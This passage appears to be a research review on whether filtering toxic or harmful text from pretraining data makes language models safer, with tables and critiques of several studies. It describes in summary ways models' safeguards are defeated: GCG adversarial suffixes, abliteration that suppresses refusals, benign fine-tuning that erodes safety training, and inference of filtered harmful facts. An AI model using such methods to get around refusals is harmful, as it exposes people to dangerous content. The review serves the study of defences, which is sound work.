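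Later developers filtered their training data more heavily. *GODEL* (2022), which presents a chatbot model meant for useful tasks as well as small talk, describes removing blocklisted words, heavily downvoted posts and whole subreddits, which left a quarter of the original Reddit data. Its developers still warned that the model might produce harmful replies, especially to adversarial input. In the 2020 warning, the stated cause was a lack of exposure. GODEL's developers instead pointed to subtle toxicity that their filters had missed, and if they were right, the remedy would be better filtering.

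### Clean text at the end of training

Gehman and colleagues did not test a model trained from scratch on clean text. GPT-1 was trained on a collection of books in which about 9% of sampled sentences scored as toxic, and the other models were trained on web text. The researchers made a cleaner model by further training GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. They also trained another copy of GPT-2 on the same number of very toxic documents.

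The test contained about 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones. Each score is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens was toxic.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 trained further on toxic text | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Training on clean text helped with both kinds of prompt. For example, when a prompt used an obscenity to call everyone going to the Coachella music festival a loser, ordinary GPT-2 continued with more obscenities, while the cleaned version wrote "and as a result, people are going to want to leave". Training on extra toxic text made the model worse on both kinds of prompt. Exposure to toxic text, without guidance about how to respond, clearly didn't make GPT-2 more resistant to toxic prompts.

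Simpler methods reduced toxicity less. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of swear words and slurs, the score for toxic prompts was 0.81. When they labelled training documents as toxic or non-toxic and then asked the model for non-toxic text, the score was 0.84, though later researchers have developed this method much further.

A method that adjusted the model's internal state as it generated text failed on an estimated 6.5% of tries, compared with about 3.5% for clean training, by the earlier formula. Its score of 0.49 looked better than clean training's because the method was so slow that the researchers generated only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to fail.

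The cleaned model still failed often. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that drew at least one highly toxic continuation from every model and method. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Others looked harmless but ended in the middle of a phrase with an obvious rude completion, such as "full of". Copying played some part, since prompts with more swearing tended to produce continuations with more swearing. But the correlation was weak (0.17), so copying can't account for most of the toxicity.

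### Clean text from the start

Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model could ever fully forget toxic pretraining data. To study this, Welbl and colleagues trained models from scratch on versions of C4 without documents whose toxicity scores exceeded one of three thresholds. They then evaluated the models with Gehman and colleagues' test.

| Training data | Share of C4 kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
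|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary C4 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Each stricter filter reduced toxicity further for both kinds of prompt, whereas we would expect stricter filtering to increase toxicity on toxic prompts at some point if lack of exposure made models fragile. Much of the reduction came from the mildest filter. When Welbl and colleagues removed just 15% of the documents, toxic continuations of toxic prompts fell from 7.8% to 3.9% by the same per-try estimate.

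Filtering also helped about as much with toxic prompts as with non-toxic ones. The strictest filter reduced the rate of toxic output per try by about 73% for toxic prompts and 68% for non-toxic ones. When the models wrote up to 100 tokens and the researchers cut off unfinished sentences, the reductions were about 86% and 91%. These results give little support to even the mild version of the warning, that filtering helps less when the user supplies the harmful text. Toxic prompts still led to toxic output more often. With the longer continuations, the most strictly filtered model produced at least one toxic text for 24% of toxic prompts, compared with 4% of non-toxic ones.

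*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) reports another experiment that supports the same conclusion. It used one language model to find and remove undesirable text from a corpus. Models trained on the remaining text had lower maximum toxicity by Gehman and colleagues' measure. The paper also repeats the mistake of treating CTRL-WIKI as evidence from models trained only on Wikipedia.

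### Was the filtered model really under-exposed?

C4 was fairly clean to begin with, so one might doubt that filtering it changed what the model knew about toxic text. Welbl and colleagues' measurements of loss suggest that it did. Loss is the average surprise of a model at each token of a text it didn't write:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

With the strictest filter, the model became much worse at predicting toxic text in particular. Loss on the least toxic documents rose by 0.17, which means that the probability the model assigned to each correct next token fell by a factor of about 1.2 on average. On the most toxic documents, loss rose by 0.9, and the probability fell by a factor of about 2.5. A classifier built on the model's internal representations also became slightly worse at detecting toxicity, with its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) falling from 0.78 to 0.73.

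The model was less familiar with toxic text and somewhat less able to recognise it, but it was also much less likely to continue a toxic prompt with something toxic. It did not become erratic either. People judged 97% of its continuations comprehensible, compared with 98% for the standard model, and 90% consistent with the prompt in topic and style, compared with 92%.

An automatic classifier produced the toxicity scores, so Welbl and colleagues asked people to check them by judging each continuation in the context of its prompt. In an example from the instructions, the prompt is that poor people don't deserve to live. Finishing the sentence with "in nice houses" counts as toxic, and finishing it with "in squalor" does not. Raters could therefore catch a model that went along with a hateful prompt in inoffensive words, which the classifier might miss.

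Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic overall, but only a quarter of the 300 texts they rated for each model came from toxic prompts. In a smaller check that used real tweets as prompts, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for a comparison group. These figures are uncertain because each group had only 100 texts.

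The ratings also suggest that the classifier overestimated the toxicity of the filtered models' text. When strong measures against toxicity were in place, most of the texts with very high toxicity scores were false alarms. One false alarm, a description of a Belgian-style beer from a filtered model with an added check on its output, scored 0.90. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictest model's continuations that scored as toxic, compared with 4% of the standard model's. The true benefit of filtering may therefore have been larger than the table suggests.

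The same bias causes harm when a classifier chooses the training data. The classifier scored 28% of tweets in African-American English as toxic, compared with 15% in the comparison group, and filtering made models worse at predicting African-American English by more than it did for the comparison group. Performance also fell more on text about women and ethnic minorities. Filtering reduced general ability too. With the strictest filter, accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below that of an unfiltered model about a third the size.

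Neither Gehman and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues tested their models in conversation, so their experiments do not show how well the models would reply to a person. A language model can avoid adding to half an insult by completing the sentence harmlessly, but a chatbot has to respond to what the person said. DialoGPT's remark about old people would be a poor reply even if a classifier did not flag it.

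Welbl and colleagues found that developers can combine filtering the training data with checking the output. In one version, the model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked an acceptable one, or the least toxic if none passed. For toxic prompts, this check alone reduced the standard model's score from 0.87 to 0.31. Combining it with the strictest training-data filter reduced the score to 0.08.

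## Does seeing toxic text help a model recognise it and avoid producing it?

Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model produced far less toxic text than their standard one, but a classifier built on its internal representations was slightly worse at detecting toxicity. If a model has to recognise toxic text in order to avoid writing it, filtering could make it harder to turn into a safe chatbot. Developers might then do better to leave toxic text in the pretraining data, or even add some, and control the model's behaviour afterwards.

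### What filtering does to recognition

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 1.5-billion-parameter models to study how choices about training data affect a model. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a classifier trained on comments from online forums. They removed documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Their version of C4 kept the pages that the usual word list excludes, so it probably contained more toxic text than Welbl and colleagues' version.

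They tested recognition and production separately. For recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and measured its AUC, the percentage of the time it ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50. For production, they skipped the fine-tuning and recorded how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt from Gehman and colleagues was toxic.

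The table gives results for two of the recognition tests. DynaHate contains hate speech collected over several rounds to be hard for classifiers to detect, and the table shows scores from the fourth round. ToxiGen contains subtle and implicit attacks on minority groups, along with harmless statements about them.

| Documents removed from C4 | Share kept | Recognition, DynaHate | Recognition, ToxiGen | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts |
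|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic (scores below 0.06) | 92% | 85.7 | 91.4 | 87.8% | 49.6% |
| None | 100% | 84.2 | 91.1 | 84.6% | 41.8% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 82.8 | 90.5 | 71.3% | 34.8% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 81.9 | 90.5 | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 75.6 | 90.2 | 55.0% | 19.8% |

Across all of Longpre and colleagues' tests, the strictest toxicity filter reduced toxic generation by 52% but recognition of toxic text by only 5%. By the per-try formula, toxic output fell by about 56% for toxic prompts and 59% for non-toxic ones. This agrees with Welbl and colleagues' finding that filtering helps about as much with toxic prompts as with non-toxic ones.

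Recognition fell by nearly nine points on DynaHate but by less than one on ToxiGen. Most of the loss came from the last step of filtering. Removing only the documents that scored above 0.5 achieved two-thirds of the reduction in toxic generation, with about a third of the loss in recognition.

The drop on DynaHate is hard to dismiss because it remained after the researchers fine-tuned each model for that task. Training on less data could explain part of the drop, since they did not train a control model on a random 61% of C4. But less data did not generally make recognition worse. Filtering out low-quality text improved recognition even when it removed more than half of C4, and so did removing the least toxic 8% of documents. The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between models may be noise.

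Models that were better at recognising toxic text did not always produce more of it. When Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the Pile, toxic generation rose by 4% and recognition fell slightly. Text about harm may therefore teach a model to recognise abuse without teaching it to be abusive, although one training run is weak evidence for that.

They advised prioritising recognition during pretraining, because other researchers had developed ways to curb toxic output afterwards. They did not test whether better recognition makes a model's toxic output easier to curb.

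### Why a rare concept might be hard to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, started from evidence that post-training bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. They reasoned that if the ability survives anyway, developers might do better to strengthen the model's concept of toxicity in pretraining, so that later training has something definite to act on.

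Their explanation of how this could work depends on the geometry of a model's activations, the lists of numbers with which it represents a text. Many researchers think that features, properties such as "this is in French" or "this is an insult", correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more than M features must let some of their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

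Li and colleagues measure how badly a feature overlaps with others by its entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, then

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, so a feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. Entanglement is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1 for a feature that points in the same direction as another or in exactly the opposite direction. The definition uses the absolute value because features with opposite directions are also completely tied to each other.

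If three features lie in a plane with their lines 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 10 degrees apart and the third is almost at right angles to both, the close pair each have an entanglement of 0.98 and the third has 0.09. The third feature is then much easier to change by itself.

Suppose a developer suppresses toxicity by moving the activations a distance α against its direction, v_tox. The reading for any other feature j then changes as well:

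change in feature j = −α (v_tox · vⱼ)

With α = 10, a feature whose cosine with toxicity is 0.8 shifts by 8, while one whose cosine is 0.1 shifts by 1. If toxicity is badly entangled with other features, suppressing it will damage some that the model needs.

Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers on sequences of four symbols to test whether rarity causes entanglement. Three cyclic Markov chains generated the sequences, each with its own rule for moving through the symbols. One might cycle through A, B, C, D and another through A, C, B, D. The researchers counted four distinct sequences per chain as features, which made 12 features for a model with only four dimensions, so at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more.

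They then made one generator's sequences rare and varied how rare they were, training ten models at each level. With little data, the rare sequences were more entangled than the others. As the data increased, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8.

By analogy, a model trained on filtered text might represent toxicity using the same directions as more common concepts. The analogy is loose because each toy sequence belongs to exactly one generator, whereas a toxic sentence shares nearly all its words and grammar with harmless ones, and whether it is toxic often depends on context.

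### Adding 4chan to the training data

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They gave every version the same amount of C4 and added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, so the total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

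The models became steadily better at classifying ToxiGen statements as toxic or not as the share of 4chan text rose. Their general ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained on the same number of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%.

The researchers also trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements using the models' activations, with one probe for each of a model's 384 attention heads. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, the probes were more accurate by an average of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This difference is small, and heads in the same model are hardly independent measurements. The number of heads with unusually high accuracy also increased, which could matter more because Li and colleagues' method of reducing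 toxicity acts only on the most accurate heads.

They then listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the C4 model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan text. The second list included "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The model may therefore have learned, in part, which groups people on 4chan insult, and a model that treats a group's name as a sign of toxicity will misjudge harmless remarks about that group.

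None of these tests measures entanglement. A probe can accurately separate toxic from harmless text even when its direction overlaps with another concept's. The Olmo experiments show better recognition of toxic text, as Longpre and colleagues also found, but the claim that toxicity became less entangled in these models rests on the analogy with the toy experiment.

### Making the models less toxic

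Li and colleagues tried several ways of reducing toxicity in the trained models. They used activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction as it writes, in this case away from toxicity. They steered the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, at three strengths. They also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Finally, they tried supervised fine-tuning on example replies and a prompt that told the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content.

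Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic). The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as a model's command of language gets worse.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*, C4 only | *RealToxicityPrompts*, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
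|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
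| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model that had seen 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the C4 model before treatment, as the earlier experiments suggested, but less toxic after both received the same treatment, whichever one was used. On ToxiGen, toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose with larger shares, although it stayed below the C4 model's.

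That pattern fits poorly with the proposed explanation that better recognition makes a model easier to control. Recognition kept improving up to 25% 4chan text, so on that explanation control should have kept improving too.

### How much of the advantage survives scrutiny

The benefit is smallest for ordinary fine-tuning, the method closest to the standard pipeline. With this method, the model with 4chan text scored 1.65 points lower than the C4 model on ToxiGen and 2.22 lower on *RealToxicityPrompts*. The two models end up nearly tied, even though fine-tuning lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by about 12 points and the C4 model's by only 2. The final scores matter more than the size of the drop because users only interact with the finished chatbot.

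The results with DPO support Li and colleagues' thesis much better. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it, by 11 points on ToxiGen and 17 points on RealToxicityPrompts, with almost the same loss. Developers also use DPO in practice.

The researchers used general-purpose data for both methods, such as instructions, code and the broad preference collection UltraFeedback. They did not use curated examples of harmful messages with good replies, the kind that Llama 2's developers collected and that had helped BlenderBot so much. Fine-tuning on such examples might teach a filtered model what it had missed, and the advantage of toxic pretraining could then disappear.

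Although the steering results look dramatic, strong steering seriously damaged the model trained with 4chan text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 1.8 on average. For the C4 model, the factor was about 1.3.

Comparing the models at similar loss is fairer. The model with 4chan text had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. Its ToxiGen score was still much lower, at 8.19 compared with 19.82. But it had no such advantage on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where it scored 14.28 and the C4 model scored 13.33.

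The evidence that toxic training text helps is stronger with weak steering. Weak steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but lowered the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the model with 4chan text and by only 5 in the other. At that strength, the model with 4chan text also did about 5 points better on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

At the medium and strong settings, steering raised loss about twice as much in the model trained with 4chan text as in the model trained without it. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should have raised its loss less. The same setting may steer that model more strongly, which would explain both its bigger drop in toxicity and its bigger rise in loss. If so, comparing the models at equal settings is weak evidence about entanglement.

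Li and colleagues also attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for a string of text which makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 82% for the one with 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. If the two samples are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is

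√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

The gap of 7.5 percentage points is therefore only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. It also comes from the setting that most damaged the model's language, and a model that writes badly may fail to produce a usable harmful answer for that reason alone.

The design leaves other explanations open too. The models with 4chan text were trained on more text, and the extra text was forum conversation, while C4 consists of general web pages. Li and colleagues did not train a model on C4 plus the same amount of polite forum discussion, so some of the benefit could come from the added volume or variety. The toxic text also came from a single website with a distinctive style. A model might learn that style as a separate way of writing, which would make it unusually easy to suppress. Mixing in toxic text from many sources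 would test this.

The experiment is also a poor test of the 2020 warning, because the C4 model was not under-exposed to toxic text. Welbl and colleagues counted 0.6% of C4 documents as toxic. If those documents were of average length, the model would have seen about 120 million tokens of toxic text. Li and colleagues therefore compared some exposure with a great deal of it.

Nor did they test the models in conversation with abusive users, and their classifier could have missed polite agreement with a racist remark.

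### What later experiments add

Later researchers have tested parts of the argument on models of one to two billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether adding raw toxic text would help at the scale of current chatbots. The experiments in which exposure helped mostly used harmful text with some kind of guidance attached.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. They rewrote harmful documents to explain the danger, turned some into requests with refusals, and in some runs inserted a warning tag into harmful text, rather than adding raw abuse. Models that saw this material from the start of pretraining separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their activations, especially when the data included tags.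 The base model trained only on safe data was the least safe.

But under ordinary text generation, the models with the cleanest separation were less safe than those that started with safe text and were given the rewritten material 20% or 60% of the way through training. Early exposure was best only when Sam and colleagues discarded draft continuations if the model was likely to produce the warning tag next. So better recognition made the models safer when the system used it. The same may be true of Li and colleagues' models, since steering relies directly on the probes while ordinary fine-tuning does not.

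Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a similar contrast between fine-tuning and DPO. They made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text just before post-training. One copy received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. After identical supervised fine-tuning, it refused harmful requests no more often than a copy that had received ordinary web text.

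Both copies then went through DPO on UltraFeedback, which made them less likely to refuse. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 in the copy trained on harmful scenarios. The researchers reproduced this protective effect in a second family of models. It nearly disappeared when the harmful scenarios were a tiny fraction of the training up to that point, and it appeared only when they came last. A copy trained on documents about how AI models should behave gained little or no protection. But the critiques may have mattered as much as the harmful drafts, and Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did not train a copy on the drafts alone.

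Other work found benefits from learning less from toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) presents a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses what the model learns from them. It cut toxicity by up to a factor of 10 relative to untreated models and up to a factor of 3 relative to methods such as DPO. The method works in both pretraining and fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that a model needs to learn freely from toxic text to become safe, but it doesn't show how a model trained this way would compare with one trained on 4chan posts and then steered.

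*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a control that Longpre and colleagues lacked, though it studies social bias in very small models. Removing every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the corpus, significantly reduced bias and slightly reduced performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences reduced performance by as much but did not reduce bias to the same extent. The reduction in bias therefore came from removing toxicity, while the loss of performance was apparently due to having less text.

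Better steering may also make toxic pretraining data less useful. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) improved the balance between low toxicity and general ability for three existing models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The steering methods it improved include the one Li and colleagues used. A developer who wants a model that is easier to steer can therefore work on the steering method instead of retraining the model on a different corpus.

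Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found evidence against the broader idea that a model must know about something to refuse it. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For one model, they replaced medical words in the training data with a placeholder, then fine-tuned the model to refuse medical questions and answer others. It refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning, and it still answered ordinary ones. A model whose training data had entire medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

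Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the findings on toxicity. A model that has never seen medical terms can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic remarks are harder to spot this way because they consist largely of words the model has seen in harmless contexts. In support of this, they found that filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. *Deep Ignorance* similarly suggests that filtering may work better against specific knowledge than against toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

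If Rathi and Radford are right, a filtered model should recognise an unfamiliar slur more easily than a polite endorsement of racism. Longpre and colleagues' results don't quite fit this prediction, since filtering hardly affected recognition of the subtle attacks in ToxiGen. But they first fine-tuned their models on labelled ToxiGen examples, which may have taught the filtered models what they had missed.

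## Is a model pretrained only on safe text safer?

Most of the experiments so far measured how a model continues a toxic sentence. A chatbot also has to decline harmful requests, which developers usually teach it to do after pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested whether safe-only pretraining helps with this. They trained one model on a whole corpus and another on only the safe part, gave both the same safety training, and sent both the same harmful requests. The safe-only model complied with more of the requests than the model trained on the whole corpus.

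### Five versions of one corpus

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web pages chosen for their educational value, along with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. They used two classifiers together to score web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5.

The scale is strict enough that mild swearing or a casual mention of something stressful scores 1. A sarcastic remark or a passing reference to politics scores 2, a brief mention of a crime scores 3, slurs and extremist beliefs score 4, and threats or instructions for illegal acts score 5. The safe-only model was trained only on web text that scored 0.

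Maini and colleagues trained other models on rewritten versions of some of the unsafe material. They had a language model retell texts that scored 1 to 3, for instance as a teacher's script or a conversation between a parent and a child. The retellings were meant to keep the facts and explain why the subject was sensitive. They turned texts that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines. They also rewrote these dialogues as short articles on ethics, which they called moral education.

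After pretraining, all five models received the same fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and safety examples, including refusals of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them again on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This kind of training on harmless material, called benign fine-tuning, can weaken earlier safety training. Finally, the researchers sent the models harmful requests from four standard collections and had a classifier judge the replies.

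The table shows the attack success rate (the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply) and the average score on nine tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus text retold safely | 33.6% | 43.5% |
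| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% or 23.0% | 42.9% |

Maini and colleagues give two attack success rates for the last version, 20.0% in their discussion and 23.0% in a chart. Adding the retold text lowered attack success by 10.2 percentage points, adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral education lowered it by at most another 5.1. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but neither rate supports that. Their best result, 8.4%, also relied on warning tags in the training data.

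They attribute the safe-only model's poor result to its never having seen unsafe patterns, which left it unable to learn how to respond to them. This repeats the 2020 warning, now with an experiment in which a safe-only model did worse than a broadly trained one.

### Was it lack of exposure?

One alternative explanation, that filtering simply produced a worse model, seems unlikely. The safe-only model trained on as many tokens as the others (600 billion), and its general ability was almost identical. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter reduced their models' ability far more.

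The safe-only corpus was also much narrower, though, and the tests of general ability might not show it, because they cover science, trivia and everyday physics but hardly anything about how people treat one another. On Maini and colleagues' scale, a news report that briefly mentions a burglary scores 3, so the filter removed such reports, along with pages containing mild medical advice or passing references to religion. Since the researchers preferred false alarms to missed harm, the filter must also have removed some entirely harmless text.

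This filter removed much of the news, history and fiction that might have taught a model about cruelty. The result may therefore support only the weaker claim that a model needs to read *about* harm, not that it needs to read harmful text. A model trained on everything that scored 3 or less would help to separate the two claims, but the comparison doesn't include one.

It also doesn't include a control model trained with an equal amount of random text removed, as *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* does. Without one, we can't tell how much of the five-point gap comes from removing harmful text in particular.

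The unfiltered corpus was already fairly clean, because web pages chosen for educational value contain less abuse than the web as a whole. Comparing it with an extremely clean corpus therefore provides little evidence about a model trained on a great deal of abuse.

Then there is chance. Maini and colleagues report one attack success rate each for the unfiltered and safe-only models, and a gap of five points isn't large. If each model had answered its own random sample of n requests, the standard error of the difference would be

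√((0.388 × 0.612 + 0.438 × 0.562) / n)

Five points would equal two standard errors if n were about 770. Using the same requests for both models makes the comparison more precise than the formula implies, but the formula accounts only for chance in which requests were chosen. Retraining either model from a different random start could also change its score, and one score per model isn't enough to estimate by how much.

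The same doubt applies to the 5.2-point gap between the unfiltered model and the one with retold text. But the safe-only model and the model with everything added are more than 20 points apart, which is hard to explain by chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that adding guidance about harm makes a safe-only model safer, and much weaker evidence that removing unguided harmful text makes a model less safe.

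### Before and after the mathematics

The stage at which a model is tested also matters. A company that releases a chatbot straight after safety training cares about how it behaves then, before any further training on mathematics. Maini and colleagues measured attack success at three stages, but only for the unfiltered model and the model with their full set of changes.

| Pretraining data | Base model | After safety training | After mathematics fine-tuning |
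|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Full set of changes | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

After safety training, both models refused almost all harmful requests, but fine-tuning them on mathematics undid most of that safety. It restored about 88% of the attack success that safety training had removed from the unfiltered model, and about 79% for the filtered model. Maini and colleagues describe the filtered model's increase as marginal, although its attack success rose from 0.7% to 23.0%.

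The two models differed by 15.3 points before any safety training and by 15.8 points at the end. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how the base models behaved, and only a little from safety training that lasted longer. The comparison is rough because the base models had to continue unfinished harmful texts, while the later models received requests.

The safe-only model's 43.8% was measured at the last stage, and *Safety Pretraining* gives no results for that model at the two earlier stages. Sam and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper, later tested their own safe-only model at all three stages. They did the same for the three models that had seen retold harmful text and refusals, either from the start of pretraining or from partway through.

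The safe-only model was the least safe of the four before safety training, but afterwards all four complied with fewer than 7% of harmful requests. The fine-tuning that developers already use was evidently enough to make the safe-only model refuse nearly all direct harmful requests, even though its pretraining data contained so little harmful text. This is evidence against a strong reading of the 2020 warning, at least for requests.

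Sam and colleagues didn't include a model trained on unfiltered text, so their results can't show whether safe-only pretraining is worse than broad pretraining. The three models that beat the safe-only one were trained on refusals as well as descriptions of harm, and either could explain why they did better.

Comparing the two papers suggests a different explanation from Maini and colleagues'. Sam and colleagues used the same test for base models, and their safe-only model complied less than 40% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the earlier unfiltered model. If those figures are comparable, filtering made the base model slightly safer, as Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues had found with toxic prompts, and the safe-only model became less safe than the unfiltered one only after safety and mathematics training.

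In that case, exposure to harmful text would mainly affect how well safety training lasts. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's results are consistent with this, since their model kept more of its refusals through later training if it had seen harmful scenarios and critiques first. But the two papers may differ in details such as how the models generated their replies, so this is a guess. Testing it would require measuring a safe-only model and an unfiltered model at every stage of a single experiment.

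Sam and colleagues' results from attacking each model with GCG make lack of exposure look less serious. Under ordinary text generation, attack success barely depended on when the model had first seen the retold text and refusals, or whether it had seen them at all. If lack of exposure left a model unable to respond to harmful text, the models that had never seen this material should have been easier to break.

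The model that began seeing this material only after 60% of pretraining also did well under ordinary text generation. By then it had read about 360 billion tokens of safe text, so a model can apparently learn later what it misses by reading only safe text.

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) altered Maini and colleagues' models to suppress refusals. The unfiltered and safe-only models then complied with more harmful requests, and the model that combined all the additions was the most robust. The study used 50 harmful prompts per model, which is too few to rank the versions precisely.

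All these tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. The warning also covers other failures, and its proponents emphasised one of those instead. The classifier checked the replies for clear and substantial examples of the requested harm, so it would not reliably detect a chatbot repeating an insult or cheerfully agreeing with a bigot. A safe-only model could therefore do well on these tests and still respond badly to abuse.

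### When a model infers harm from safe facts

Filtering can also fail because a model can infer the harmful answer from what it has learned. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Safe Data* using MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They decided which drugs cause which effects, labeled each effect as safe or unsafe, and generated all the text about them from templates. Real web text is harder to study because people disagree about which of it is safe, and nobody can check everything a model was trained on.

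Each fact can appear in two directions. A forward fact starts with a drug and gives its effect, while a reverse fact starts with an effect and names a drug that produces it. Here is an example with two invented drugs, Zorvane and Peldrin:

| Effect | Forward fact | Reverse fact |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Zorvane lowers blood pressure. | A drug that lowers blood pressure is Zorvane. |
| Unsafe | Peldrin causes heart failure. | A drug that causes heart failure is Peldrin. |

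Li, Tang and colleagues count only the last of these as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to hurt another person. They treat the forward fact about Peldrin as harmless, since a patient may need to know about side effects.

Suppose a developer removes every reverse fact with an unsafe effect from the training data, such as "A drug that causes heart failure is Peldrin." The data still contains "Peldrin causes heart failure," along with facts about Zorvane and many other safe drugs in both directions. From the safe drugs, the model can learn a general rule that if a drug has an effect, the drug is a correct answer to the question of what produces that effect. It can then apply the rule to Peldrin and give the poisoner an answer that appears nowhere in the training data.

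To see whether models do this, Li, Tang and colleagues trained small models (135 million parameters) from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of text, then fine-tuned them to answer safe questions and refuse harmful ones. All the models refused harmful questions when asked directly, so the researchers used two ways of getting past the refusals.

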